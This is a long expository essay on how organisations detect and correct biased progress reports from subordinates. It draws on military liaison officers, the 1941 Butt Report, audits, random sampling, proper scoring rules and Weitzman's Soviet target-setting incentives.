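A principal can also give too much credit by counting the wrong thing. In August 2023 the US Navy's Constellation frigate programme reported that the ship's functional design was 92% complete. In 2024 GAO recommended that the programme measure the quality of the design documents it received from the shipbuilder instead of their quantity. The programme changed its measure and, according to RINA's *Constellation class frigates slip further behind schedule*, reported in December 2024 that the design was 70% complete, despite 16 more months of work. This can happen without any cheating, because a shipbuilder can deliver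 a document on time and still have to redo much of it.

A task should count as finished only when it has passed a test or someone other than the builder has accepted it. If it later needs redoing, the principal should stop counting it as finished.

#### Rewriting the plan

When a job is far behind, the subordinate may ask for a new *baseline*, the plan and budget against which the principal measures progress. Suppose that at month 10 the road contractor gets a new plan that matches performance so far, with £7.5 million and 1.25 months for each of the remaining 12 stretches. The plan is realistic, but if the count starts again from zero, the next report will show the contractor exactly on time and on budget. Someone who joins the board in month 11 may never find out that the job is heading for £150 million and 25 months.

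A job sometimes needs a new baseline because the old plan has become impossible or the principal has added work. Christensen and Heise classed 46 of their 155 contracts as having unstable baselines, mostly because the government had added substantial work. Efficiency measured over six-month periods was stable after the halfway point in 15% of those contracts, compared with 39% of the others. A projection based on recent months is therefore less reliable if the plan has changed a lot.

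Any new baseline should need the principal's approval, and the principal should keep the old one. Each report can then show progress against both and list any work added since the original plan. The principal will also need the old plan when judging the contractor's next job, because overrun ratios calculated only from the latest baseline would make almost any contractor appear to finish on time.

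## Observers and evidence from outside the reporting chain

Earned value figures come from the subordinate, so a principal who doubts the subordinate's dates has some reason to doubt the figures too. The principal can get evidence elsewhere. Commanders have long sent their own officers to look, and governments hire reviewers and auditors. Sometimes a camera or satellite has already recorded what happened.

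### The directed telescope

The military historian Martin van Creveld used the term *directed telescope* for a commander's private means of looking at any part of his own army, the enemy or the ground. His reasoning, quoted in Engel's *The Role of Battle Captains in Brigade and Battalion Tactical Operations Centers* (1999), is that reports become less specific as they pass through more stages and follow more standard forms, until they may mean almost nothing. A commander can still use them to decide what to ask, but needs another way to get the answers.

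The "directed telescope" was usually a handful of trusted officers who took the commander's questions to a unit and brought the answers straight back to him. *The Directed Telescope* (Griffin, 1985), a study for the US Army, traces the practice from Alexander the Great to the Second World War.

According to Engel, Napoleon had two such groups. Eight to twelve experienced adjutant generals went on distant missions with little guidance, and about a dozen younger officers carried messages and answered narrower questions. Griffin quotes some of their orders. General Bertrand was to leave for Worms at dawn, check that the Guard was ready to cross the river, and later find out whether a surprise attack could take the fortress of Hanau. Lebrun, an aide, was to visit a corps and describe its infantry, artillery, supplies, hospitals and commander, and the rumours going round. Napoleon already received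 regular reports from his corps, but he found them short of detail, and they often left out morale and the quality of leadership.

Field Marshal Bernard Montgomery used a similar system when he commanded the British 21st Army Group in Europe in 1944 and 1945. He had six to eight liaison officers at a time, mostly majors, and picked them himself. All had fought, and many had been wounded. Most did not want a career in the army, which Griffin finds surprising but which may have helped, because they had less to gain by pleasing the generals they visited.

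Montgomery's officers set off after the morning briefing. He told one of them, the Canadian major Dick Malone, to bring back "no highlights, exact details". Malone was to find out where the front line really ran, how far forward the patrols were, where each company had its command post, how much ammunition was left, and how many men the unit had lost. He also had to ask the unit's commander in person about the next day's plan. Montgomery then questioned each officer closely. Winston Churchill once watched for nearly two hours as they reported on different parts of the front, and thought the system an invaluable cross-check on reports from the various headquarters.

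#### Resentment, interference and deception

The officers' hosts often saw them as spies. Phantom, a British regiment whose patrols radioed news from the front directly to senior headquarters, repeatedly had to explain itself to American commanders in Normandy. It told its officers to send facts, not opinions, and to name the source of each. General George Patton's Third Army had similar patrols, which some hosts compared to the Gestapo. Third Army overcame the suspicion by requiring the host unit's operations staff to approve every message, and divisions then began asking for patrols. But this rule also let host units keep bad news out of the messages, so the patrols had become a faster way to send the units' own accounts.

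Observers with too much power cause a different problem. Joseph Joffre, who commanded the French armies early in the First World War, dismissed many commanders after bad reports from his liaison officers, who were young captains and majors. Griffin counts this as an abuse of the system. The dismissals must also have made the remaining commanders careful about what they said in front of these officers. German staff officers in the same war visited a fixed stretch of the front every week, with a questionnaire on morale, supplies and fortifications. The units came to accept them and told them more. But an observer who becomes this familiar with a unit may start to protect it.

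Observers can also be wrong. Griffin writes that some commanders took their observers' accounts at face value and lost battles as a result, though he gives no details. An officer who spends the visit talking to headquarters staff will probably report what the staff would have written anyway.

Griffin concludes that the benefits far outweighed these problems, but his evidence can't really establish that. He chose cases according to the sources available at his college, and most of them are famous commanders. He doesn't compare them with similar commanders who had no such officers. Napoleon also had his aides with him in 1812, when his invasion of Russia failed.

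### Evidence that needs no witness

In the summer of 1941, British bomber crews returning from Germany reported whether they had attacked their targets. They flew at night and often calculated their position from speed, heading and time, so an honest report could be wrong by many miles. Some aircraft carried cameras that photographed the ground as the bombs fell. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, had the civil servant David Bensusan-Butt compare the photographs with the crews' reports.

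The Butt Report of August 1941 used more than 600 photographs from about 100 raids in June and July. Butt checked how many of the crews who claimed to have attacked the main target had been within five miles of it. This was a generous test, since a circle with a five-mile radius covers nearly 80 square miles.

| Aircraft recorded as attacking the target | Share within five miles |
|---|---|
| All | 1 in 3 |
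| Over French ports | 2 in 3 |
| Over Germany | 1 in 4 |
| Over the Ruhr, the main industrial area | 1 in 10 |
| At full moon | 2 in 5 |
| At new moon | 1 in 15 |

About a third of the aircraft sent out did not claim to have attacked the main target. Only about one in five of all the aircraft sent out got within five miles of it.

The rows differ so much that a commander who knew only the average, that a third of claims were right, would have been too pessimistic about the French ports and far too optimistic about the Ruhr. Senior officers in Bomber Command disputed the findings, and the sample was questionable because only some aircraft carried cameras. If the better crews tended to get the cameras, the true figures were even worse. Churchill told the head of the air force to give the report his most urgent attention, and from 1942 the bombers had a radio navigation aid, Gee.

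Commanders in the war in Ukraine have much more of this kind of evidence. On 20 November 2025 Valery Gerasimov, the chief of Russia's general staff, told President Putin that Russian troops had taken the city of Kupiansk. Ukraine denied it. On 12 December President Zelensky published a video of himself beside the sign at the entrance to the city, and Ukrainian forces said they had retaken parts of it. Putin did not withdraw the claim, and said a week later that the sign stood outside the city. His objection had some merit, because a video filmed at the sign could not by itself show who held the streets. But Zelensky could hardly have stood there if the Russian account had been complete.

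A commander can also lose his job over a false report, though outsiders may never learn why he was removed. In November 2024 Russian media reported the removal of General Gennady Anashkin, who commanded Russia's southern group of forces in Ukraine. Russian war bloggers had complained of false reports about captured villages near Siversk and linked his removal to those reports, but a source quoted in the Russian press called the removal a planned rotation.

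#### Lights at night

Satellites can provide a check on what a government reports. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022), the economist Luis Martínez compared countries' reported economic growth with the growth in their light at night. Richer places are usually brighter, and governments don't control the satellites. If every country reported honestly, a 10% increase in light should come with about the same increase in reported output in a dictatorship as in a democracy.

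Martínez compared countries' reported GDP with the night-time light recorded by satellites. He found that the same increase in light went with a larger increase in reported GDP in more authoritarian countries. He estimated that autocracies overstate yearly growth by as much as 35%, so a country growing at 4% might report 5.4%.

The main criticism is that light is only a partial measure of output. If autocracies tend to grow in ways that produce less light, their figures would look inflated even when accurate. The satellites of the period also could not distinguish well between very bright places, so they missed some growth in city centres. The gap remained after Martínez allowed for many differences between countries. He also found that it was larger where governments had more reason to exaggerate or less to stop them, a pattern that false reporting explains more easily than a difference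 in lighting does. His method works on averages over many countries and years. It would be weak evidence against one country's figure for one year, because light also changes for reasons unrelated to growth.

### What local officials let through

A principal learns little from an inspection if the subordinate can arrange what the inspector sees. During China's Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign, launched in 1958, to industrialise the country and collectivise its farms, local officials competed to report record harvests. The government announced a 1958 grain harvest of 375 million tonnes and cut the figure to 250 million the following year. The figure in later statistics is about 200 million. The state based the amount of grain it took from the villages partly on such reports. Tens of millions of people died in the famine that followed.

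Mao travelled to see the crops himself. His doctor, Li Zhisui, wrote in *The Private Life of Chairman Mao* (1994) that the party chief of Hubei province had made peasants dig up rice from distant fields and replant it along Mao's route. By his account, the plants stood so close together that officials needed electric fans to stop them rotting. This is one man's memoir, and historians have disputed parts of it, but officials need only know a visitor's route in advance to stage such a display.

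Career incentives seem to have made the reporting worse. *Concealing Corruption* (Pan and Chen, 2018) cites research on the famine by Kung and Chen, who found that provincial leaders with more to gain from promotion were more likely to falsify grain procurement figures, and that this raised the death rate.

Citizens can also report on officials, and they have less reason to protect them. In China, local propaganda departments read complaints that people post online and pass a selection up to the next level of government. But the departments' staff depend for promotion on the prefecture's leaders, whose misconduct the complaints may describe.

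Principals rarely find out what such a selection leaves out. Pan and Chen could, because someone had leaked the emails of one prefecture's propaganda department. The emails contained both the reports that the department kept for itself and the ones it sent to the province. Between January and November 2014 the department noted 1,412 complaints and passed on 590 of them, or 42%. The share depended on whom the complaint accused:

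| Complaint of wrongdoing by | Complaints | Sent to the province | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prefecture itself | 78 | 17 | 22% |
| Counties with ties to prefecture leaders | 187 | 71 | 38% |
| Other counties | 136 | 68 | 50% |

A county counted as tied to the prefecture's 14 top leaders if at least two of them had been born or had worked there. The department also treated similar complaints differently. It told the province that police in one county were accused of torturing people into confessing, but not that officers in another were accused of beating citizens outside a meeting on social stability.

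Pan and Chen also considered whether the department was just passing on the most important or most reliable complaints. After allowing for this, they found that complaints against the prefecture were still about 21 percentage points less likely to be passed on. The result for the tied counties was weaker and could more easily be due to chance. The study covers one prefecture and one channel, so the province may have heard about some cases in other ways.

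The department mostly hid things by leaving them out. The complaints that reached the province were all real, so checking them would not have exposed the bias. The province would have had to look for the missing ones, many of which were still on public websites that the prefecture could not censor. The province could have drawn its own sample of posts from those sites and counted how many appeared in the reports.

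### Independent reviews

Outside reviewers avoid some of these problems, but a principal has to choose them, and the choice can decide the result. In 2019 the British government asked Douglas Oakervee to lead an independent review of whether to continue with the HS2 railway. He had chaired HS2 Ltd, the company building the line. His deputy, Lord Berkeley, was a well-known critic of the project. The review, published in February 2020, supported HS2. Berkeley had published his own report against it a month earlier. Someone who knew only the two men's histories could have predicted both conclusions, so the government learned little from either.

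A standing body has less at stake in any one project. The Infrastructure and Projects Authority, which then monitored the British government's largest projects, rated the first phases of HS2 red in July 2023, meaning that successful delivery appeared unachievable. In June 2025 the government published James Stewart's review of how ministers and officials had overseen the project. Stewart blamed, among other things, pressure to start building before the design was mature and the Department for Transport's weak oversight of HS2 Ltd. The government accepted all his recommendations.

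By then the main construction contracts were five years old. A review that begins when a project is plainly in trouble can explain what went wrong and help the next project, but it comes too late to correct the reports ministers relied on when they signed. To correct such reports in time, someone has to check them while they still look good.

### When auditing makes staff more guarded

Routine checking has its own difficulties. *The Dynamics of IT Project Status Reporting* (Keil, Smith and colleagues, 2014) examines nine computer projects run by one American state. An oversight board read monthly reports on each project and questioned managers in public meetings. The state could not pay for a large project unless the board had certified it. The researchers interviewed 95 people, some more than once.

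They found misreporting on eight of the nine projects. On five of them, they saw a full cycle of distrust. Staff thought the auditors' questions were unfair or useless and began telling them as little as possible. The auditors noticed, concluded that the staff were incompetent or hiding something, and asked more questions, which made the staff more guarded.

Few people told outright lies. One supervisor knew that a training programme could not finish by its deadline. The monthly report contained the figures that proved it, but he didn't point this out and the auditors didn't work it out for themselves. Managers on another project met every release date by quietly removing features. People on a third project told the auditors that $500,000 was for data, but spent some of it on hardware and training. Some agencies were said to split their projects into pieces small enough to escape the board's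 oversight altogether.

In one case, an auditor asked a manager whether there was a schedule showing which counties would get a new system next. The manager said no, because the planned order of counties had no dates yet and he had decided to answer only the exact question. The head of the agency soon heard that the project had no schedule.

The interviews suggest why people behaved like this. Telling the auditors about a problem brought more questions, sometimes in front of 50 people, and little help in solving it, so staff had reason to disclose less. One manager complained that any information he gave would be used to "come back and hit you". Staff also saw the monthly report as a chore and looked for the least work that would satisfy the auditors. The auditors gave most of their extra attention to the reports they trusted least, so the managers who already felt persecuted got more of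 it.

The study does not show that auditing increased misreporting overall, because the board audited all nine projects and there was no unaudited group for comparison. Mark Keil's earlier work had also already found many biased reports elsewhere. Two of the nine projects suggest that auditing can reduce misreporting. On one, the agency had paid out half the contractor's budget for a tenth of the promised functions. The auditors threatened to bring in an outside firm at the agency's expense, the reports changed, and the auditors eventually eased off. On the only project without misreporting, the auditors had annoyed the managers by insisting on attending their monthly meetings, but the two sides then met and agreed on what the reports should contain.

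Keil and colleagues suggest breaking the cycle by having each side reveal its methods to the other. The auditors had a list of more than 100 checks and kept it secret, because they thought staff would otherwise write their reports to fit it. Staff should know the standard, such as what counts as a finished feature, or they will resent being judged by it. But they shouldn't know which features the auditor will inspect. One agency's head of IT used to phone a board member before each meeting to get the questions, which he said left him "75% prepared". He got on better with the board than most of his colleagues did, but the board learned less from his answers because he knew the questions in advance.

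### What makes a check informative

A principal learns something new from a check only if the check can go wrong in different ways from the report. Suppose 60 of a contractor's 100 jobs are on time and 40 are late. The contractor reports the 60 correctly, admits that 10 are late, and claims that the other 30 are on time. Of the 90 jobs reported as on time, 30 are late, or one in three.

An inspector who works from the contractor's own records will find the 10 delays that the contractor admitted and none of the 30 that it hid, so one in three of the 90 jobs reported as on time will still be late. An inspector who visits the sites but spots only half of the hidden delays is more useful. That inspector and the contractor would both call 75 jobs on time, and 15 of those, or one in five, would be late.

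This is why the photographs were good evidence about the bombing. They had faults of their own, such as cloud, but if a crew was lost over the Ruhr, its mistake did not affect what the camera recorded. It is also why Montgomery's officers had to establish the position of patrols and company posts, which they could go and see.

Visits also reveal more when they are unannounced. Suppose a contractor runs ten sites, four of them behind schedule, and can make any one site look finished if it has a day to move people and equipment there. A principal who gives a day's notice will always see a site that looks finished. An unannounced visit to a randomly chosen site has a 40% chance of finding it behind schedule, and five such visits to different sites have about a 98% chance of finding at least one that is.

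Only the time and place of a visit have to be secret. A principal can tell everyone that about one site in five will be visited each month. This is fairer than a surprise campaign and may lead sites to report more honestly, since nobody knows whether their own site is next. Regular visits are weaker because sites can prepare for them. If the inspector comes on the first Monday of every month, the staff will tidy up beforehand.

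The inspector should also ask questions that the subordinate cannot prepare for. "Show me the last three test failures and what you did about them" is harder to rehearse than "Is everything on track?", particularly if the inspector picks the part of the system. The inspector can put the same question to the manager and to the people doing the work, and ask about any difference in their answers. The inspector can do all this without being hostile. An American staff manual of 1937 listed sympathy, meaning a wish to help rather than criticise, among the qualities of a good liaison officer.

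Unpredictable questions make it harder to compare sites or follow one site over time. The German staff officers' fixed questionnaire made such comparisons easier. A principal can keep some comparability and some unpredictability by asking a few standard questions at every site and choosing the rest on the day.

### Correcting the rest from a few random checks

A principal who can check only a few reports can still use the results to correct the others, as long as the reports to be checked are chosen at random.

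Suppose 40 crews are laying cable. After ten months they report a total of 1,000 km out of the 2,000 km planned. The principal picks eight crews at random and measures what they have laid.

| Crew | Reported (km) | Measured (km) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 |
| 2 | 15 | 13 |
| 3 | 20 | 15 |
| 4 | 25 | 20 |
| 5 | 30 | 25 |
| 6 | 30 | 23 |
| 7 | 35 | 29 |
| 8 | 45 | 35 |
| **Total** | **210** | **168** |

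The eight crews have laid 168/210, or 80%, of what they reported. If the other crews exaggerate to a similar extent, all 40 have laid about 80% of 1,000 km, which is 800 km. In general the corrected total is

total reported by everyone × (total measured in the sample / total reported in the sample).

The correction moves the expected completion date back five months. By the crews' figures, they have laid 100 km a month and need ten more months. By the corrected figures, they have laid 80 km a month and have 1,200 km left, which will take 15 months at the same pace.

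The principal could instead ignore the reports and multiply the average measured length, 21 km, by 40 crews, which gives 840 km. The standard error of this estimate (its typical error due to which crews happened to be measured) is about 112 km, compared with about 12 km for the estimate that uses the reports. The reports are biased, but they distinguish well between crews that have laid a lot and crews that have laid little, and the eight measurements are enough to remove most of the bias. The reports would have helped much less if some crews had been honest and others had doubled their figures.

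The same approach works for claims that are either true or false. If the principal checks 20 of 200 completion claims at random and finds 4 false, the best guess is that about 40 of the 200 are false, but the true share could easily be anywhere from 8% to 42%. Halving that range takes about four times as many checks. Finding no false claims is also less reassuring than it looks, because if 5% of all claims were false, 20 random checks would still miss them all 36% of the time.

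The principal may want to check the more important claims more often. This won't distort the overall count of false claims if the principal estimates each group separately. Suppose 20 of the 200 claims concern safety, and the principal checks ten of those and ten of the other 180. Three of the checked safety claims and one of the other checked claims turn out to be false. That suggests 6 of the 20 safety claims and 18 of the other 180 are false, for a total of 24. Combining the checks would give 4 false claims out of 20, and a misleading estimate of 40 among all 200.

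The principal also has to keep to the sample. If a crew says its site is closed that day and offers another site, accepting it lets the crew choose the evidence. It's better to insist on visiting the original site, or to treat the claim as unproven, since the crews with the most to hide are probably the most likely to say their site is closed. For the same reason, checks prompted by a tip-off or a suspicious report should stay out of the calculation, even if they help find individual problems.

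A correction based on this month's checks may be wrong next month. Crews that know about the measurements may start to report accurately, and multiplying their figures by 0.8 would then make the total too low. So the principal has to keep checking a few reports each month, even after a run of good results.

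## Rewarding accurate forecasts

A principal who finds out how jobs end can also pay subordinates for accurate forecasts. This reduces shading only if an honest forecast is the subordinate's best choice, and some obvious payment schemes make honest forecasting a bad choice.

### Scoring a stated chance

Suppose a subordinate believes he has a 60% chance of finishing by Friday. The principal counts success as 1 and failure as 0, and fines him in proportion to the gap between his stated chance and the result. If he says 60%, the gap is 0.4 when he finishes and 0.6 when he doesn't, so the expected gap is 0.48. If he says 100%, the expected gap is only 0.4. The fine therefore encourages him to say 100% when he believes 60%.

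Squaring the gap solves the problem. The result is called the *Brier score*, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950 for weather forecasts. Lower scores are better.

| He says | Penalty if he finishes | Penalty if he doesn't | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |

In general, if he believes the chance is *q* and says *r*, he expects a penalty of

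*q*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *q*)*r*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*r* − *q*)².

His report doesn't affect the first term, and the second is smallest when *r* equals *q*. A *proper scoring rule* is one under which people expect to do best by stating their real belief.

The Brier score also rewards discrimination, which means telling apart jobs that are more and less likely to succeed. If 70% of jobs succeed, a subordinate who forecasts 70% for every job will average 0.21. One who can sort the same jobs into a half with a 90% chance of success and a half with a 50% chance will average a better (lower) score of 0.17.

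But the score also depends on how predictable the jobs are. An honest forecaster averages about 0.05 on jobs with a 95% chance of success and 0.24 on jobs with a 60% chance, so the principal should compare people only on similar jobs. In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, a chapter on intelligence analysts, Tetlock and Mellers warn that managers could improve their accuracy scores by making more easy predictions or by getting errors reclassified as "almost right".

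A forecast can also turn out wrong because someone acted on it. Suppose a subordinate gives a job a 30% chance of finishing by Friday, and the principal sends two more engineers, who finish it on time. The subordinate receives a penalty of 0.49, the square of the 0.7 error, even though the warning was useful. The principal can avoid this by asking for a new forecast once the engineers arrive and scoring only that one.

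A proper scoring rule gets people to report what they believe, but their beliefs may still be wrong. The students in the planning-fallacy experiments were on average 74% certain of finishing their school assignments on time, but only 37% did. If each had said 74%, their average penalty would have been 0.37, compared with 0.23 if each had said 37%. A reward would have given them a reason to study their own records, but not the information in them. Tetlock and Mellers review research which found that having to answer for one's judgements improves calibration in some conditions, but in others makes people defensive and more committed to a failing course.

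### Letting the subordinate set the target

Soviet factory managers used to earn bonuses for meeting output targets, so they had reason to persuade the planners that their factories could produce very little. A reform that began in 1971 let each factory choose its own target and made the bonus depend on the target chosen. Weitzman (1976), in *The new Soviet incentive model*, worked out which target a manager would choose.

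The planners set a fixed sum and three rates. The bonus is the fixed sum plus

- *β* × target + *γ* × (output − target), if output reaches the target;
- *β* × target − *α* × (target − output), if it falls short.

The rates must satisfy *γ* < *β* < *α*. (Weitzman uses *α* and *γ* the other way round.) Suppose *γ*, *β* and *α* are 2, 3 and 6, and the manager knows that the factory will make 100 units. Excluding the fixed sum, a target of 90 earns the manager 290, a target of 100 earns 300, and a target of 110 earns 270, so the manager does best by reporting the true figure.

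Managers usually don't know their output in advance. Let *F* be the chance that output falls short of the target. Raising the target by one unit gains *β* − *γ* if output reaches it anyway, and loses *α* − *β* if output falls short. A manager who cares only about the average bonus will keep raising the target until the two balance:

(1 − *F*)(*β* − *γ*) = *F*(*α* − *β*), so *F* = (*β* − *γ*) / (*α* − *γ*).

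With rates of 2, 3 and 6, *F* is 1/4. The manager picks a target that he expects to beat three times in four.

This can work for dates too. Suppose a contractor earns £3,000 for each week earlier that he promises to finish and £2,000 for each week he finishes before the promised date, but loses £6,000 for each week he is late. Promising one week later costs him £1,000 if he would have been on time and saves him £3,000 if he would have been late, so he promises a date he thinks he has a 75% chance of meeting. If the contractor with ten past jobs expected his next 8-week job to overrun as those did, he would promise 14.4 weeks, in effect correcting his own report. If he had learned nothing from those jobs, he would promise closer to 8 weeks and lose money.

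The principal can get the contractor to choose the most useful date by setting the rates so that (*α* − *β*)/(*β* − *γ*) = *E*/*L*. As in the earlier formula for the best date to plan on, *E* is the harm from each week by which the date is too early, and *L* is the harm from each week by which it is too late. Weitzman advised setting *β* by the value of a unit promised in advance, *γ* by the value of an unexpected unit, and *α* by the harm from falling a unit short.

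The Soviet rules required *α* to be at least 30% above *β*, and *γ* at least 30% below it. If both gaps were exactly 30%, a manager would choose the target they had an even chance of meeting. Weitzman saw no sign that the planners had seriously analysed what the rates should be. Factories reportedly struggled to understand the system, and planners were reportedly unsure how strictly to apply it after unforeseen events. Weitzman thought the scheme clever but wanted to see it work before judging it. He also suggested it for American cost-plus contracts, where the government needs an honest estimate early but a builder who must bear part of any overrun has reason to give a high one.

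In 1978 Jacob Gonik described a similar scheme for salesmen at IBM Brazil. The company gave each salesman an objective, and he replied with a forecast. If the forecast was exactly right, his bonus was 120% of a standard amount, multiplied by his sales as a share of the objective. A salesman who sold exactly his objective got 120% if he had forecast it, but 90% if his forecast was 50% too low or too high. In Weitzman's terms the rates are in the proportion 1 : 2 : 3, so a salesman should forecast the figure he has an even chance of beating.

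*Salesforce Incentives, Market Information, and Production/Inventory Planning* calls this scheme perhaps the best-known way to get salespeople both to work hard and to disclose what they know. The paper compares the scheme with other pay plans using a mathematical model, so it can't show how much IBM's forecasts improved.

### When good results raise the next target

Suppose a factory that has always made 100 units finds that it could make 110. If *β* is 3, the factory earns 30 more this year by promising and making the extra 10. But if the planners then decide the bonus has become too easy and cut the fixed sum by 30, the factory must make 110 units every year to earn what it used to earn for 100. A manager who expects this cut may prefer not to report that the factory could make more.

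Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, calls the use of current results to set future targets an almost universal feature of economic planning. It creates a *ratchet effect*, in which the manager has to weigh a higher reward now against harder targets later.

A contractor who finishes a 12-week job in 9 weeks may be given only 9 weeks for the next one, so he has reason to wait until week 12 to hand over the work. If he does, his record will show accurate forecasts, but the principal won't learn that he could work faster.

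The obvious remedy is to promise not to change the terms. Soviet planners were supposed to fix theirs for five years. Weitzman thought this would make the problem less acute, though the authorities had tinkered with earlier schemes. Such a promise is hard to keep because the results contain the information a planner wants. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole observe in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* that planners typically revise their schemes after seeing how firms perform. Laffont and Tirole (1988) showed that when the principal can't commit to future terms, efficient and inefficient firms tend to behave alike, so their results reveal little about what each could do.

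Competition may be a better protection than a promise. In *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011) found substantial ratchet effects in an experiment without labour-market competition, and introducing competition nearly eliminated them, whether the market favoured firms or workers. A contractor with other customers can leave one that punishes speed, but a department inside a ministry usually can't.

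It's less clear how often the effect occurs among senior managers. *The Ratchet Effect* (2022) shows that the usual statistical tests can find the effect where it doesn't exist. The paper proposes using surveys from 2011 to 2019 to check whether good results make managers see their next target as more difficult.

### Stakes outside the scheme

A subordinate may gain more from an optimistic report than he loses by being inaccurate. Suppose the principal fines him £1,000 times his Brier score, but each extra percentage point of confidence he reports is worth £4 to him, because confident people tend to get the next contract. If he believes the chance of success is 60%, he does best to report 80%, which gains him £80 and adds £40 to his expected fine.

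Small exaggerations carry little expected penalty because the penalty grows with the square of the exaggeration. To reduce the exaggeration from 20 points to 2, the principal would have to make the fine ten times as large, up to £10,000 for a single bad forecast, which few employers could do. *Performance Incentives with Multiple Instruments* notes that career incentives are pervasive in real organisations while performance pay is relatively uncommon, so the outside stake will often be larger than the fine.

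Concern for their careers can also discourage people from revising their forecasts. In a model by Li (2003), a person of average ability may repeat an early report despite new evidence, because consistency makes them look competent. A contractor who forecast in January that a job would finish in June may still say June in May, despite signs of delay. The principal can remove this incentive by asking only once, after all the evidence is in, but by then it may be too late to act on a delay.

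Reducing the outside stake may be easier than outbidding it. If two managers compete for money and each benefits only from his own project, both have reason to exaggerate. In *Incentives in Teams*, Groves (1973) designed pay rules that lead managers of separate units to report accurately, essentially by making each manager's pay depend on how the other units do as well. The manager of the weaker project then gains by letting the money go to the stronger one. For a similar reason, Stockfisch proposed that the Pentagon give each military department a larger but fixed budget and more freedom to divide it, so that exaggerating the case for a weapon would no longer win money from the centre.

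Dislike of risk also distorts forecasts, usually towards caution. The subordinate who believes the chance is 60% can say 50% and be fined 0.25 whatever happens, which raises his average fine by only 0.01. Under the Soviet formula, a manager who fears a bad year will set a lower target than the rates imply, perhaps one he expects to beat nine times in ten. The planners will read it as a three-in-four target unless they know how cautious he is. Paying small amounts on many forecasts helps, because no single result then matters much.

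### Making the result match the forecast

People who control the work can also change the outcome to match their forecast. A subordinate rewarded only on a Brier score could report no chance of finishing by Friday, stop working, and get a perfect score. The principal therefore has to reward finishing as well as accurate forecasting. The Soviet formula rewards both, and an extra unit of output always adds at least *γ* to the bonus.

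But with rates of 2, 3 and 6, an extra unit is worth 6 below the target and only 2 above it. A manager who is two units short this year and expects to beat next year's target can borrow two units from next year, gaining 12 now and losing only 4 later, without producing anything extra. Weitzman saw a benefit in the same incentive, because managers will work harder to reach a promised figure, so planners can rely on it more.

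Managers may also call unfinished work finished. *Paying People to Lie* (Jensen, 2003) describes a heavy-equipment manufacturer whose managers shipped incomplete machines from England to the Netherlands to record the sales in time for their bonuses. Workers then completed the machines in a warehouse near the customer, at greater cost. The managers' target was a budget, not their own forecast, but a contractor who is £6,000 a week worse off after the promised date has the same reason to hand over something that doesn't work. When payment depends on meeting a date, someone other than the person being paid therefore needs to decide whether the job is done.

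### Judging a report against the boss's own view

A boss may have to judge a forecast without knowing the outcome, either because it hasn't happened yet or because the project was cancelled. Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) showed how this can teach people to agree with their boss. The economist Robin Hanson explains the model plainly in *Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. The boss has a rough estimate of some quantity and wants an employee to work at finding a better one. He has nothing else to compare the employee's answer with, so he pays more the closer it is to his own.

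Suppose an engineer is rewarded for matching her boss's estimate, and she concludes from studying a job that it has 20 weeks left. If she knows nothing about his estimate, 20 is also her best guess of it, so she does best by reporting it honestly. If she hears that he expects 12 and is sure this is true, she does best by saying 12. If she thinks the rumour has only an even chance of being true, she says 16. The boss sees an expert coming close to his own view and grows more confident in it, although her evidence points against it. She also has less reason to study the next job, because she gains more by finding out what he thinks.

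Prendergast concludes that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay and accept less effort in return for honesty. The model also predicts that more decisions will move to the centre.

Hanson objects that a boss in this position should hide his opinion until the reports are in, whereas real bosses surrounded by yes-men usually make their views plain. He suggests that bosses' own superiors judge them partly by whether their staff agree with them. Block (2001), in *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of "Yes Men"*, argues that the real problem is in government, because companies run by yes-men lose money and tend to go bankrupt. That may be true eventually, but a large company can survive years of bad reports, and its directors need accurate dates in the meantime.

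A principal who asks for completion dates can often avoid the problem by writing the forecasts down and judging them when the job ends. It is also easy to collect everyone's date before mentioning one's own.

If there will be no outcome to check forecasts against, the principal could ask several people and pay them for agreeing with one another, which is called *peer prediction*. Some payment rules make honesty the best strategy when each person has seen simply "good" or "bad". *Binary-Report Peer Prediction for Real-Valued Signal Spaces* (2025) finds that these rules generally fail when impressions vary by degree but people must still choose one of two answers. An engineer who thinks a job is only just off track may then earn more by saying "on track" if she expects her colleagues to say so.

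### Taking targets out of pay

Jensen wanted companies to keep budgets for planning but stop using them to decide pay or promotion. In a typical bonus plan, a manager gets no bonus below about 80% of the budget target, a lump sum on reaching that level, and more as results rise, up to a cap at about 120%. Managers therefore argue for low targets. Once the year starts, a manager just short of the threshold pulls sales forward, while one who is sure to miss it, or has reached the cap, pushes them into next year.

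Jensen's alternative is a bonus that rises in a straight line with performance, regardless of the budget. If the bonus is 1% of sales, a manager who sells £10 million gets £100,000 whether the budget was £8 million or £12 million, so he has no financial reason to argue about the budget. In one of Jensen's cases, a beverage company's regional head of sales forecast low demand so that he could easily beat the figure. The production staff believed him, and the region ran out of the company's core product during an important holiday season.

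The usual objection is that targets make people work harder. Jensen quotes a review by the psychologist Edwin Locke, who counted more than 500 studies of goal setting and found positive results in about 90% of them. One survey found an average improvement of 16% in real organisations. BenefitsPRO's *Motivating salespeople* (2017) reports a more recent field experiment, in which Doug Chung and Das Narayandas of Harvard tested bonus plans on the sales force of an Indian manufacturer. They found that bonuses for meeting goals worked better than unconditional ones. Threatening to take a bonus away worked no better than offering one, although the managers had expected it to work better.

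Jensen replied that such studies rarely count what gaming costs. He had found only one that measured the effect of goals on dishonesty, a laboratory experiment by Maurice Schweitzer and colleagues. It recorded how often people lied about their performance when they were close to reaching a goal:

| Instruction | Share of times people lied |
|---|---|
| "Do your best" | 14.8% |
| A goal, with no payment for reaching it | 34.8% |
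| A goal, with payment for reaching it | 48% |

These figures support Jensen's concern, but his remedy seems incomplete, because removing the payment while keeping the goal would eliminate only about 40% of the extra lying. Jensen conceded that there was no good statistical evidence on whether targets do more harm than good. His estimate that reform could raise productivity by 50–100% in some workplaces relies heavily on one machine shop, where the sociologist Donald Roy worked for almost a year.

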